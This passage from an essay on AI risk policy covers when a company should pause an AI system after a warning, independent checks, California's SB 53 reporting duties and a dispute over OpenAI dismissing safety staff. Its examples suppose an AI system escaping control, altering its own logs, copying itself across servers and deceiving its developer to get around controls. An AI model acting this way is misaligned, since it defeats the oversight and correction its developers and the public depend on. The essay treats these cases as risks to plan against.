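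(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

By the cost-loss rule, the long shutdown is worthwhile above 9%, because $900 million is 9% of $10 billion. The company should therefore not close the system for six months when the report first arrives, but should do so if the team confirms it. These are the average costs of each policy, including damage from incidents that it fails to prevent:

| Policy | If 1 report in 50 is real | If 1 report in 500 is real |
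|---|---|---|
| Keep running | $200 million | $20 million |
| Pause and check, then close if confirmed | $85 million | $54 million |
| Close for six months at once | $900 million | $900 million |

A bad enough record of false alarms can justify ignoring a report. In this example, the company should keep running if fewer than about one report in 165 is real. But if the possible damage were $1 trillion, pausing would be worthwhile even if only one report in 18,000 were real. It therefore takes far more false alarms to justify ignoring a warning of catastrophe than a warning of moderate harm.

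The company could instead keep the system running while it checks, which would save $5 million. But pausing is better if a real incident has more than about a 3% chance of doing its damage within the day.

A short pause is easy to undo, unlike the missile launch that Petrov's alarm could have triggered. With a runaway AI system, the irreversible harm may come from doing nothing. But a pause could also do harm if hospitals depend on the system, and a six-month closure could drive customers away for good. A rival might also keep running a model with the same fault, in which case the company that shut down would take all the losses and remove only part of the danger.

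The company may also weigh the costs differently from everyone else. If it would have to pay for only 5% of the damage, keeping the system running would cost it $10 million on average, much less than pausing and checking. It would therefore keep the system running, even though this is the wrong decision for society. Grace's commenter worried about a shepherd who calls too often because his sheep are at risk, but a company may respond too rarely because most of the damage would fall on other people. Someone outside the company should therefore have a say in the decision.

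### An independent second source

As with missile warnings, the check has to be independent of the first alarm. A second AI model from the same developer may share the first one's flaws, and a system that has escaped control might alter its own logs. Better checks include records held by another company, such as a cloud provider, and outside evaluators with access to the system.

Some alarms are easy to check because scientists already understand the danger. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could answer him because cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's particles have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has an equally strong argument that advanced AI will be safe, so an official can't dismiss an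 AI warning by appealing to expert consensus.

Outside evaluators may be too slow in an emergency. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face independently. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in in July, and METR published its report in late August. The report was useful for understanding the incident, but it would have come far too late to stop one in progress. Ferguson (2026) reports in *AIpocalypse Now* that Amodei has proposed placing "embedded evaluators" from outside organisations inside AI companies. These evaluators would already know the systems when an alarm came.

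Demands for proof can use up the time for action even when each demand is reasonable. Suppose an AI system is copying itself to other servers, and the number of copies doubles every six hours. Engineers find eight copies and can remove at most about 1,000, so they have seven doublings, or 42 hours, to act. If managers ask for a 12-hour internal review, a 24-hour outside review and a board meeting 12 hours later, they will reach a decision after 48 hours, when there are about 2,000 copies. If Yudkowsky is right that experts can dispute every sign, a board that insists on certainty will never have it.

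Companies can avoid this by deciding in advance how long a check may take and what happens when time runs out. If a pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, the sensible default is to pause until someone shows that the system is safe. For a six-month closure, those who want it should have to provide stronger evidence. Another reason to settle these rules early is Ferguson's view that decisions tend to become irrational once everyone is talking about an issue. He cites the sudden agreement in September 2026 to slow AI development as an example.

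### Reports short of a public alarm

A researcher who is not ready to warn the public can still tell her managers, an outside evaluator or a government office, and say how confident she is. A false alarm does little harm to public trust when it goes to people who can check it, such as engineers who inspect a dam before anyone alerts the residents.

Reporting small problems lets people practice responding before a large one arrives. But whoever gives the warning needs to make clear that the problem is small, because people who hear an alarm tend to imagine a large one. Counter-terrorism officials deal with this by agreeing beforehand on alert levels and a response to each.

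California has made some private reports compulsory. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

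A legal duty largely removes the fear of looking foolish, since a company that files a required report is not predicting a disaster. But SB 53 is mainly a system for reporting incidents that have already happened. A loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also qualify if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might not qualify. The law also gives the office that receives the reports no power to order a pause.

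Private channels work only if employees feel safe using them. On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked for it to be removed.

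OpenAI gave a different account, saying the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company does need rules about what its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited in.

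The dispute could discourage warnings whichever side is right. In a public letter, the three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. If employees believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, some will say nothing and others will resign and go straight to the public, as Coxon did. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to address it. It does not list outside evaluators, so it might not protect someone in Korbak's position.

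A private report can also fail because the people who receive it do nothing, as happened at Target in 2013. A researcher who reports a danger privately should therefore give a deadline for an answer, based on how fast the danger could grow. If the deadline passes without a check or a pause, and the people at risk could still protect themselves, she has a much stronger case for warning them publicly.
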